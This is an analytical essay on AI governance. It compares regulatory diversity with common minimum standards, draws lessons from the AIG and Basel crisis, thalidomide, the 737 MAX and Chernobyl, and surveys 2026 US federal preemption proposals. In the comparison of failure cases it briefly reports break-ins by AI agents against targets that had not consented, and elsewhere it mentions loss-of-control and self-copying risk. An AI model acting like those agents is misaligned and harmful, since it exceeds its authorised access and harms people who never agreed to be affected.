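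AIG engaged in the kind of regulatory arbitrage that people fear in AI. Its supervisor in Washington was the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, because AIG owned a savings bank with $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG's choice of this weak regulator and its decision to set up the unit in London contributed to its failure.

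*Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010), the agency's own account, reports that authorities in more than 100 countries supervised some part of AIG. In January 2007 the EU accepted the agency's supervision of the group as equivalent to European standards. But the official who ran the team later told ProPublica, in *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*, that "we missed the impact" of clauses that required AIG to hand over collateral if markets fell or its credit rating dropped.

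By the end of 2005 the unit had about $80 billion of commitments under these swaps, and the securities behind them depended largely on subprime mortgages. When the prices of those securities collapsed, AIG couldn't produce the collateral. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion. By May 2010 the government's authorised support stood at $181 billion. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010) criticised the rescue but thought it had helped to avert a financial collapse.

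AIG is a good example of the weakest-regime view, because one badly supervised company endangered banks in countries whose regulators had little say over it. But a common rulebook, the Basel rules, had created demand for one of AIG's products, which hardly anyone regulated. According to Habayeb's *Regulatory Capital Transactions*, AIG also had $379 billion of swaps on European mortgages and company loans at the end of 2007, and their main purpose was to help banks, mostly in Europe, meet their capital requirements.

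People still argue about how much the swaps mattered. Finn points out that AIG's state-regulated insurance companies had also lost money by lending out securities and putting the cash into mortgages, though as an official of the agency he had reason to spread the blame. Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the commission, blamed government housing policy. He said the commission had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011).

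The same weakness existed on a larger scale in shadow banking, the sector that included conduits. Shadow banks borrow short-term and lend long-term, as banks do, but escape bank regulation. Romano puts the sector's gross liabilities at about $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with $14 trillion for traditional banks, although the gross figure overstates the sector's size. The Federal Reserve collected no data on most of the sector. Romano accepts the economist Gary Gorton's view that a run on shadow banking set off the crisis, so even in her account the danger built up where rules were lightest.

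Iceland shows how one regime's mistake can hurt people in other countries. Its regulators, who weren't accountable to foreign depositors, let Icelandic banks expand quickly and take deposits in Britain and the Netherlands. When the banks failed, Iceland refused to repay those depositors, and in March 2010 its voters rejected a plan to do so.

### When do common standards help?

In *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006), each country's regulator cares about its own banks' safety and profits. Dell'Ariccia (2016), in *Governance and Policy Challenges*, explains why such regulators end up too lenient. A stricter rule makes foreign banks safer too, since banks deal with one another, but the home regulator ignores that benefit while counting the business its own banks lose to foreign rivals. A common regulator would consider the effects on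 everyone and set a stricter standard, but it can't fit the rule to each country if it must apply the same standard everywhere.

A much simpler model than theirs shows the trade-off. Suppose a country's regulator chooses strictness *s* while its neighbour chooses *t*, and values the result at

*as* + *bt* − *s*²/2 − *c*(*s* − *t*).

Here *a* is the benefit of strictness at home, *b* is the benefit of the neighbour's strictness, *s*²/2 is a burden that grows as the rule tightens, and *c* is the business lost by being stricter than the neighbour. A regulator acting alone chooses *s* = *a* − *c*. A common regulator that adds up both countries' results chooses the average of their two values of *a*, plus *b*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 2:

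| Values of *a* in the two countries | What each chooses alone | Common standard | Change for the country that needs more strictness | Change for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 11 | 11 and 9 | 16 | +29.5 | +5.5 |
| 16 and 8 | 14 and 6 | 16 | +58 | −38 |

Two countries both gain from the common standard if their needs are similar, but if their needs differ a lot, one loses and would refuse to join. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez likewise find that common regulation is more likely among similar countries, and that every country will prefer it only if the common standard is stricter than the strictest country's own. A compromise halfway between the existing rules would therefore not win everyone's support.

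Partial agreements are even harder. Countries that agree on strict rules lose business to countries outside the agreement, and those outsiders have less reason to join once the members have made themselves safer. This suggests that a coalition of countries that are careful about AI might not grow into a worldwide one by itself.

Harmonising only some of the rules can also backfire. Acharya (2003), in *Is the International Convergence of Capital Adequacy Regulation Desirable?*, studies countries that share a capital requirement but differ in how readily they keep failing banks alive. Leniency in one country weakens the position of banks in stricter ones. If central banks care about their own banks' owners, those in stricter countries may become lenient too, which Acharya calls a "regression toward the worst closure policy". A common AI testing standard could have the same weakness if governments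 still differed in whether they stopped models that failed the tests.

These models and Romano's argument are about different errors. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez assume that regulators know which rule would be safer but have too little incentive to adopt it, which a common regulator can correct. Romano worries about what regulators don't know, and having a common regulator doesn't in itself fix that. Basel was meant to correct bad incentives, but its treatment of mortgages was wrong partly because regulators didn't know enough. AI regulators face both bad incentives and a lack of knowledge.

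Governments were able to correct Basel's error, at great cost. They rescued banks and raised capital requirements, and the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* finds that the AIG rescue produced unexpected financial returns. But people did not get back the jobs and homes they had lost in the recession. Under the revised accord, mortgages still count as safer than company loans. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), Romano proposes letting countries depart from Basel under supervision, so that fewer of them share the next error.

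### Thalidomide

In October 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The drug eventually went on sale in more than 40 countries. It can damage an embryo in the first weeks of pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other injuries. Many of them died in infancy.

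In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration counted 17 children born with malformations linked to thalidomide. Richardson-Merrell had applied for approval to sell the drug in September 1960, and the law then allowed sales to begin after 60 days unless the agency objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept returning the application as incomplete. The safety data looked inadequate to her, and she noticed a British report of nerve damage in patients, though she did not suspect birth defects at first. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to the malformations, and Grünenthal withdrew it within weeks. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

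Having a separate regime protected Americans because thalidomide harmed only families who used it, so a country could keep it out of its own pharmacies by refusing approval, whatever its neighbours did. The protection was imperfect. Richardson-Merrell had given pills to more than 1,000 doctors for trials, and some women had obtained the drug abroad. But the United States had roughly four times as many births as West Germany, where the drug injured several thousand children, so approval in 1960 could have been disastrous. The delay by Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, also allowed time for evidence to arrive from injuries to children in countries that had approved the drug earlier.

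Not all of the 40 or so countries that sold thalidomide had made their own judgement of it. West Germany and Britain did not require an official safety review before a new drug went on sale, so their error was not having a rule. East Germany reviewed thalidomide and rejected it.

Withdrawing the drug prevented new injuries but could not undo existing ones. In 1962 Congress also began requiring companies to prove that a drug works, and American patients then waited longer for some good medicines. The agency approved the heart drug propranolol for angina only in 1973, years after British doctors had begun using it. Deciding independently let the United States keep out a dangerous drug but also delayed a useful one, and in both cases other countries' experience helped to show who was right.

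### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation had many national regulators in 2017, but they relied heavily on one assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft that March, and other countries largely accepted its findings, as they usually do for foreign designs. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The regulators and Boeing all missed or underestimated the same fault: software called MCAS, which most pilots didn't know existed, could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor.

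On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and no other major regulator grounded it. On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing 157 people.

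Regulators started to act separately only after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, after almost everyone else. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and may have had mixed motives. The FAA said it had been waiting for data that connected the two crashes. China's two-day lead over the United States probably saved no lives, but it showed that a country could refuse the aircraft without American permission. Indonesia and Ethiopia had had the same power all along. The harm crossed borders because other regulators relied on the FAA's approval when they let the aircraft in.

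The European Union Aviation Safety Agency did its own review before letting the MAX fly again. It looked beyond MCAS at the other flight controls, ran its own test flights, and got Boeing to agree to add a third source for the reading that had wrongly triggered the software. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. It has since examined critical parts of new American designs more closely itself. This adds time and expense for manufacturers, but it gives a second team the chance to find problems the first one missed.

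Chinese airlines did not resume flying the Boeing 737 MAX until January 2023. By then it had flown elsewhere for two years without another fatal crash, so China may have kept it grounded after it was safe to fly. If so, Chinese airlines and Boeing bore most of the cost.

### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a design that only the Soviet Union built. Graphite kept the chain reaction going while water cooled the core and absorbed some of the neutrons, so the reaction sped up if the water boiled away. The control rods had graphite sections at their ends, so inserting the rods to shut down the reactor could briefly raise its power. Soviet specialists noticed this in 1983 but did not correct it, and the operators on duty did not understand the danger.

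In most Western reactors the water helps to keep the reaction going, so losing it tends to slow the reaction down. Most also have a strong containment building, which Chernobyl lacked. Other countries had reached different judgements about what was safe enough. Finland, for example, bought Soviet reactors of another type in the 1970s but insisted on adding Western-style containment. Because of these differences, engineers didn't have to worry about the same explosion at hundreds of plants worldwide.

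Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread beyond the Soviet Union. Workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation on 28 April, before Moscow had announced the accident. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months, and more than 300,000 people eventually had to leave their homes. A group of UN agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation, but other estimates are much higher.

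After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union changed the fuel and control rods in its remaining RBMK reactors, and Russia has kept some of them running. Within five months, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to warn one another of radioactive releases that could cross borders. The land around the plant remains closed. Strict Swedish safety rules could make Swedish reactors safer, but only distance protected Sweden from a Soviet one.

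### Which case would an AI failure resemble?

The answer depends on how the failure spreads:

| How the AI failure spreads | Closest case | Could one country protect itself with a stricter rule? |
|---|---|---|
| It harms people only where a government allows the product | Thalidomide | Yes, by refusing the product |
| A company sells one flawed model worldwide after one regulator or auditor approves it | 737 MAX | Yes, if it makes its own checks |
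| Many organisations rely on models with the same weakness and fail together | Banking | Partly, since it can avoid the weakness but not the wider damage |
| An accident under one regime reaches countries that had no say | Chernobyl | Hardly, except by strengthening its own defences |
| The harm keeps spreading and nobody can stop it | None | No |

A faulty hiring tool or medical chatbot belongs in the first row. The 737 MAX is the better comparison for an ordinary frontier model, because a few companies sell nearly the same product everywhere and few regulators can test it. If hospitals and banks in many countries come to depend on the same few models, the banking crisis becomes more relevant. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were closest to Chernobyl in how they spread, though they did far less damage. The agents' targets had not agreed to the tests and could not have refused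 them.

Even Chernobyl is a weak guide to the worst AI failures. Fallout thins with distance and decays over time, but an engineered disease can multiply as it spreads, and so could an AI system that copies itself. Many of the losses in these four cases were permanent for the people who suffered them, but none was irreversible for humanity, and each time there were still regulators, in the country that had made the mistake and elsewhere, who could change the rule.

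## Can a common minimum keep the benefits of diversity?

Governments can keep separate AI regimes but agree on a common minimum, or floor, which every regime must meet and may exceed. The American federal minimum wage works this way, since a state can require employers to pay more but can't let them pay less. A ceiling, by contrast, limits how strict a regime may be. A federal law with a ceiling usually sets the minimum as well, so states can be neither stricter nor more lenient. This arrangement, called full preemption, leaves a single rule for the whole country.

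Floors and ceilings have very different effects when the central rule is wrong, as the American legal scholar William Buzbee explained in *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007). If a federal floor is too low, states can still pass stricter laws, and courts can still award damages to people the federal rule failed to protect. If the federal rule is also a ceiling, nobody else can make up for its weakness, and a lobby that wins in Washington doesn't need to win again in each state.

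A floor gives no such protection against a common rule that is too strict, because every jurisdiction has to apply it. The earlier model of five regimes can quantify both effects if the body drafting the common rule has the same error rates as each regime (10% for false permissions and 30% for false refusals). Under a floor, a technology is legal in a country only if it passes both the common test and the country's own.

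| Arrangement | Contained harm: average share of the world harmed | Cross-border harm: chance of catastrophe | Chance that every country refuses a good technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate regimes | 10% | 41% | 0.24% |
| One rulebook | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| A floor that five regimes may exceed | 1% | 4.1% | 30% |

With a floor, a country suffers contained harm only if the floor and its own rule are both too lax (0.1 × 0.1, or 1%). A cross-border catastrophe requires both the floor and at least one of the five regimes to be too lax (0.1 × 0.41, or about 4%). On this measure the floor is better than either alternative. But on average 51% of the world would go without a good technology whose benefits stay where it is legal, compared with 30% under the other two arrangements.

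These results are the best a floor can give, because they assume every government also makes its own judgement. Basel's capital rule was a floor too, and most governments simply adopted it. If all five regimes do that, the results are the same as under one rulebook. If a floor on a cross-border danger is too low, four strict governments can't make up for a fifth that stops at the minimum.

### Three ways to divide the rules

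Trager and colleagues propose something close to a pure floor, which would cover civilian AI but not military systems:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards wherever enough of them accept the same ones.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the companies.
3. An International AI Organization checks whether the country meets the standards. It certifies countries, not companies.
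4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.
5. After a transition period, a country may have to impose these penalties in order to keep its own certificate.

Sanctions often fail because each country would rather leave the cost to others. The fifth step reverses this incentive, because a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own access to the other members' markets. Trager and colleagues borrow from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. National regulators would inspect companies, so a country with leading laboratories would not have to show their secrets to foreigners. A poorer country could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

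The penalties work best on countries that need the members' markets more than the members need theirs. AI now helps to write so much software that a ban on American or Chinese goods made with AI would cover a large part of world trade. Members might prefer to weaken the standard rather than impose one. An import ban also does little against a company that keeps its best model for internal research, although withholding chips might work.

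Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* describes a procedure that would let countries depart from the common Basel banking rules. A country proposes a departure, and other countries review it. If they approve it, they monitor its effect on risk in the world's financial system and disallow it if that risk rises. Basel already lets countries be stricter, so the procedure matters most for rules that are more lenient or of a different kind. It would let a country leave a minimum that is too strict or aimed at the wrong thing, which a floor alone does not allow.

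An AI version might let a country replace a training-compute threshold with tests of what models can do. But the reviewers may share the mistake in the common rule. In 2005 a panel of bank regulators might well have seen nothing wrong with the treatment of mortgage securities. A more serious weakness is that monitoring helps only if the danger builds up slowly and governments can still reverse it. For example, withdrawing permission to publish a dangerous model's weights would come too late once they were public.

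A third design keeps the goal common and lets the methods vary. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, think that legislatures lack the technical skill to specify how companies should control AI, while industry standards bodies have the skill but no democratic mandate to decide which risks are worth taking. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark is at Anthropic. Under their proposal:

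1. A government sets an outcome, such as how often a bank's AI may approve a fraudulent transaction.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that outcome.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulators compete to find better methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.
5. The government audits the regulators against the outcome.

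A private regulator could hold licences in many countries. Governments could recognise one another's approvals, or they could require different outcomes and perhaps pay more for regulation that fits them.

The weakness of regulatory markets is that companies choose their regulator. If five licensed regulators each have an independent 10% chance of being too lax about a dangerous product, a company that can find a lenient one gets permission 41% of the time. AIG also chose its own regulator. Government audits are supposed to prevent this, and they probably could for fraud, because a year's figures would expose a careless regulator. They would be much less useful for an engineered pandemic, because careless and careful regulators would both have perfect records until one happened. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances.

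| Design | What is common | What can vary | Can a country be more lenient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Minimum safety standards and trade penalties | Stricter rules, enforcement and all other AI policy | No |
| Supervised departures | The default rule and the review procedure | Any departure the reviewers approve | Yes, with approval |
| Regulatory markets | The outcome within each jurisdiction | Methods and the choice of regulator | Yes, by setting a weaker outcome |

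### Floors and ceilings in Congress

Congress rarely takes over a whole area of policy, and the mere fact that state laws differ has not usually been enough to justify preemption, according to the Carnegie Endowment. More often it divides responsibility with the states. The main federal proposals of 2026 would divide it in different places:

| Proposal | Floor or ceiling? | For which rules? |
|---|---|---|
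| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Both, for three years | Floor on catastrophic-risk duties; ceiling on state rules about developing models |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Both | Transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Senator Cantwell's framework (October) | Floor; no decision yet on a ceiling | Safety standards, testing and audits for frontier models |
| Amodei's principles (November) | Floor, probably with a ceiling | Risk assessment, testing, evaluators inside companies and the pace of development |

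Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but left them free to regulate use, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The federal duties on transparency and outside audits would have expired with the preemption after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

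Dividing the rules this way resembles Koonin's distinction between use and development. It makes some sense, because a lax state law on AI development can endanger people everywhere, so there is a good case for a national minimum. An article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, goes further and argues that only the national government should regulate frontier models, because biological weapons threaten the whole country and a state's authority ends at its borders. That is a good reason for a national minimum, but it doesn't explain why stricter rules in California would make the country less safe.

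A better argument for a ceiling is that a state's strict rules can also affect people in other states. Several leading developers are in California, so a mistaken Californian ban on training could deny a useful model to everyone. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, would accept that risk. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he calls for a federal floor for existential safety, national security and cross-border harms, with states free to go further. He thinks independent bodies will come up with ideas that a single regulator never would. This is true only if the states think independently, and New York's frontier law mostly copies California's.

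On 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing their draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The most detailed commentary, the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace*, explains that the ceiling on state rules now covers three functions instead of all development rules, but that the bill would still displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

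This ceiling would be stricter in some ways than the laws it would replace. A developer would have 72 hours to report losing control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's definition generally requires actual harm. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law described so far includes that power.

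So in the short run the states might lose little. But they would lose the ability to correct the next mistake, and two features of the bill make that more worrying:

- The official in charge could raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Canary Institute wants the official to be able to lower the compute threshold instead. That seems right, because models are gaining abilities with less training.
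- Nothing ties the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency rules, the ban on state transparency rules would remain, permanently.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles on 7 October. Under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). This would be a stricter minimum than the FRONTIER Act's reporting and audit duties. But the framework has no legislative text, and her staff have not settled how the government would enforce it, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing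 role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Cantwell seems inclined to leave states some room. She thinks a blanket rule would be ineffective if it ignored niche state laws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bipartisan pair of senators acknowledge need for federal AI standard* (2026). Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that any federal framework "must be a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, also wants a federal standard to deal with the patchwork.

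### Amodei's proposals and their critics

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended "surgical" preemption, which would leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Four months later, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. The bill would have preempted some state AI laws. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)).

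Safety advocates were angry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. If so, the draft would have limited the federal government's power to regulate AI as well as the states'. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

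Dario Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline published at the end of November. He asks for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If he still wants the surgical preemption of state law that his company recommended in June, these rules would be a national minimum, and states could not set stricter ones for the safety functions they cover.

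Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable, since leading companies can pay for evaluators and withstand waiting periods more easily than newcomers can. Leaving states free to be stricter would not reduce this danger, because a common minimum that is too demanding would shut out small rivals everywhere.

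Others worry that Amodei is too optimistic. He thinks that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, and that companies can build AI safely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes him for asserting, rather than arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, his rules are too lax, and a ceiling would stop states from adopting stricter ones.

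The midterm elections made federal legislation more likely but did not settle this question. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, when sponsors will have to reintroduce any unpassed bills. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Before the elections, the Institute for Law & AI calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a moratorium on state laws. Now Democrats will need Republican support, and preemption is an obvious concession. A floor combined with a ceiling may therefore be easier to pass than a floor alone.

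### Do the major powers already agree on a minimum?

An international minimum requires less agreement than a complete rulebook, and some writers think governments are already close to one. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) makes the boldest case. It argues that rival powers disagree about chips, trade and who should have access to models but share four fears: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that people can't control. It also finds growing agreement on training-compute thresholds, testing before release and quick reporting of serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that four measures, including written safety frameworks and risk assessments, recur in American state bills and foreign rules. It calls them an "emerging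 global baseline".

There is also some evidence of cooperation between governments. In his essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both countries could use a hotline without agreeing on anything else.

But the evidence for convergence comes from very different kinds of documents. South Korea has a law, the United Arab Emirates' example is a framework from the company G42, and one of China's examples comes from a research laboratory in Shanghai. The American order makes testing before release voluntary and rejects licensing. A company can ignore or rewrite its own framework much more easily than it can ignore a law.

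Governments can also share a fear without agreeing on when to stop a model. A Chinese regulator and an American legislator might both worry about mass manipulation but have opposite ideas of what counts as manipulation. GCSP's article says nobody disputes the four risks, but also says the fourth, loss of control, is the most debated. A common minimum matters most for that risk, because one lax regime may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

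The agreement on compute is even less reassuring. GCSP recommends combining evidence of unusual capabilities with a reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 training operations, well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If dangerous models can be trained with less compute than that, governments that adopt the band would all make the same mistake.

Governments could probably agree now on how to report incidents, and perhaps on testing. They are much further from agreeing on a common minimum that would require any of them to stop a model.

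### What if the minimum is wrong?

A common minimum is still a single rule. If it is too strict, no country is allowed to relax it. If it is too lax about a cross-border danger, stricter national rules help only if every country with a capable developer adopts them. And if it measures the wrong thing, governments may feel safe and stop looking for the right one. Several methods can make such an error less likely or less harmful, but each has a drawback.

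**The minimum could be narrow.** Sundeep Waslekar, whose research group produced the report behind GCSP's article, wants common thresholds to cover only the four gravest risks. A mistake would then leave most AI policy unaffected, and countries could keep trying different rules for hiring software and medical chatbots. But a narrow rule is no more likely to be right about the risks it covers, where mistakes are most dangerous. The drafters could also miss a fifth danger, as the officials in the railway story overlooked exploding boilers.

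**A common minimum could specify outcomes instead of methods.** A treaty might forbid companies to release a model that gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen, however much computing went into it. Such a rule would still apply as training methods advance, and countries could enforce it with different tests, which would help them find what one another's tests miss. It is harder to enforce than a limit on computing, because inspectors can count chips but have to predict what people will do with a model. Two honest evaluators may also disagree about what "substantial" means.

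An expiry date works better for a ceiling than for a floor. States can again correct a lax rule once a ceiling expires, but the end of a floor lets the most lenient regimes go back to their old rules, which may be what the floor was there to prevent. The June draft would have ended both at once. Congress could instead let the ceiling expire and keep the floor until it passed a replacement, with a fixed date for reviewing the floor. Even three years may be too long for a ceiling, because at the pace METR estimates, AI would advance as much in that time as it would have in nearly six years at its earlier pace.

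**Let any of several regulators block a system.** This deals most directly with a minimum that is too lax, because a dangerous technology gets through only if every regulator misjudges it. It is the hierarchy of Sah and Stiglitz, in which every judge must approve. With *n* independent regulators and the error rates used above, the chance of allowing a dangerous technology is 0.1^*n* and the chance of refusing a good one is 1 − 0.7^*n*:

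| Regulators that can block | Dangerous technology allowed | Good technology refused | How many times worse the danger must be to justify the last regulator added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 51% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 66% | 16 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 76% | 114 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 83% | 800 |

The last column shows how many times larger the loss from a dangerous technology must be than the gain from a good one for each added regulator to be worth having, assuming the two kinds of technology are equally common. A second regulator cuts false permissions by 9 percentage points but adds 21 points of false refusals, so the loss must be more than 21/9, or about 2.3, times the gain. Each further regulator raises this threshold sevenfold. If only one technology in a hundred is dangerous, every threshold is 99 times higher, and even a second regulator is worth having only if the loss is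 more than about 230 times the gain.

Giving every regulator a veto would therefore be absurd for customer-service chatbots but could be sensible for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The table also assumes that regulators make errors independently. If they rely on the same evaluators, adding vetoes has less effect on either type of error.

Temporary blocks would reduce the harm from blocking good technologies. The FRONTIER Act would limit the Commerce Department's initial orders to 45 days and its final orders to 90 days. The department could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger. Governments could combine time limits with voting, so that any one of five regulators could impose a pause but three would have to agree to extend it. After the vote on extension, 0.9% of dangerous technologies would get through and 16% of good ones would stay blocked, although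 83% of good ones would still face the initial pause.

Neither the United States nor China seems likely to give the other even a 45-day veto over its leading companies, since the other could use it to slow a rival. A government could more easily share the power among its own agencies. The FRONTIER Act would instead let only the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk, and even the president could not do so by another route.
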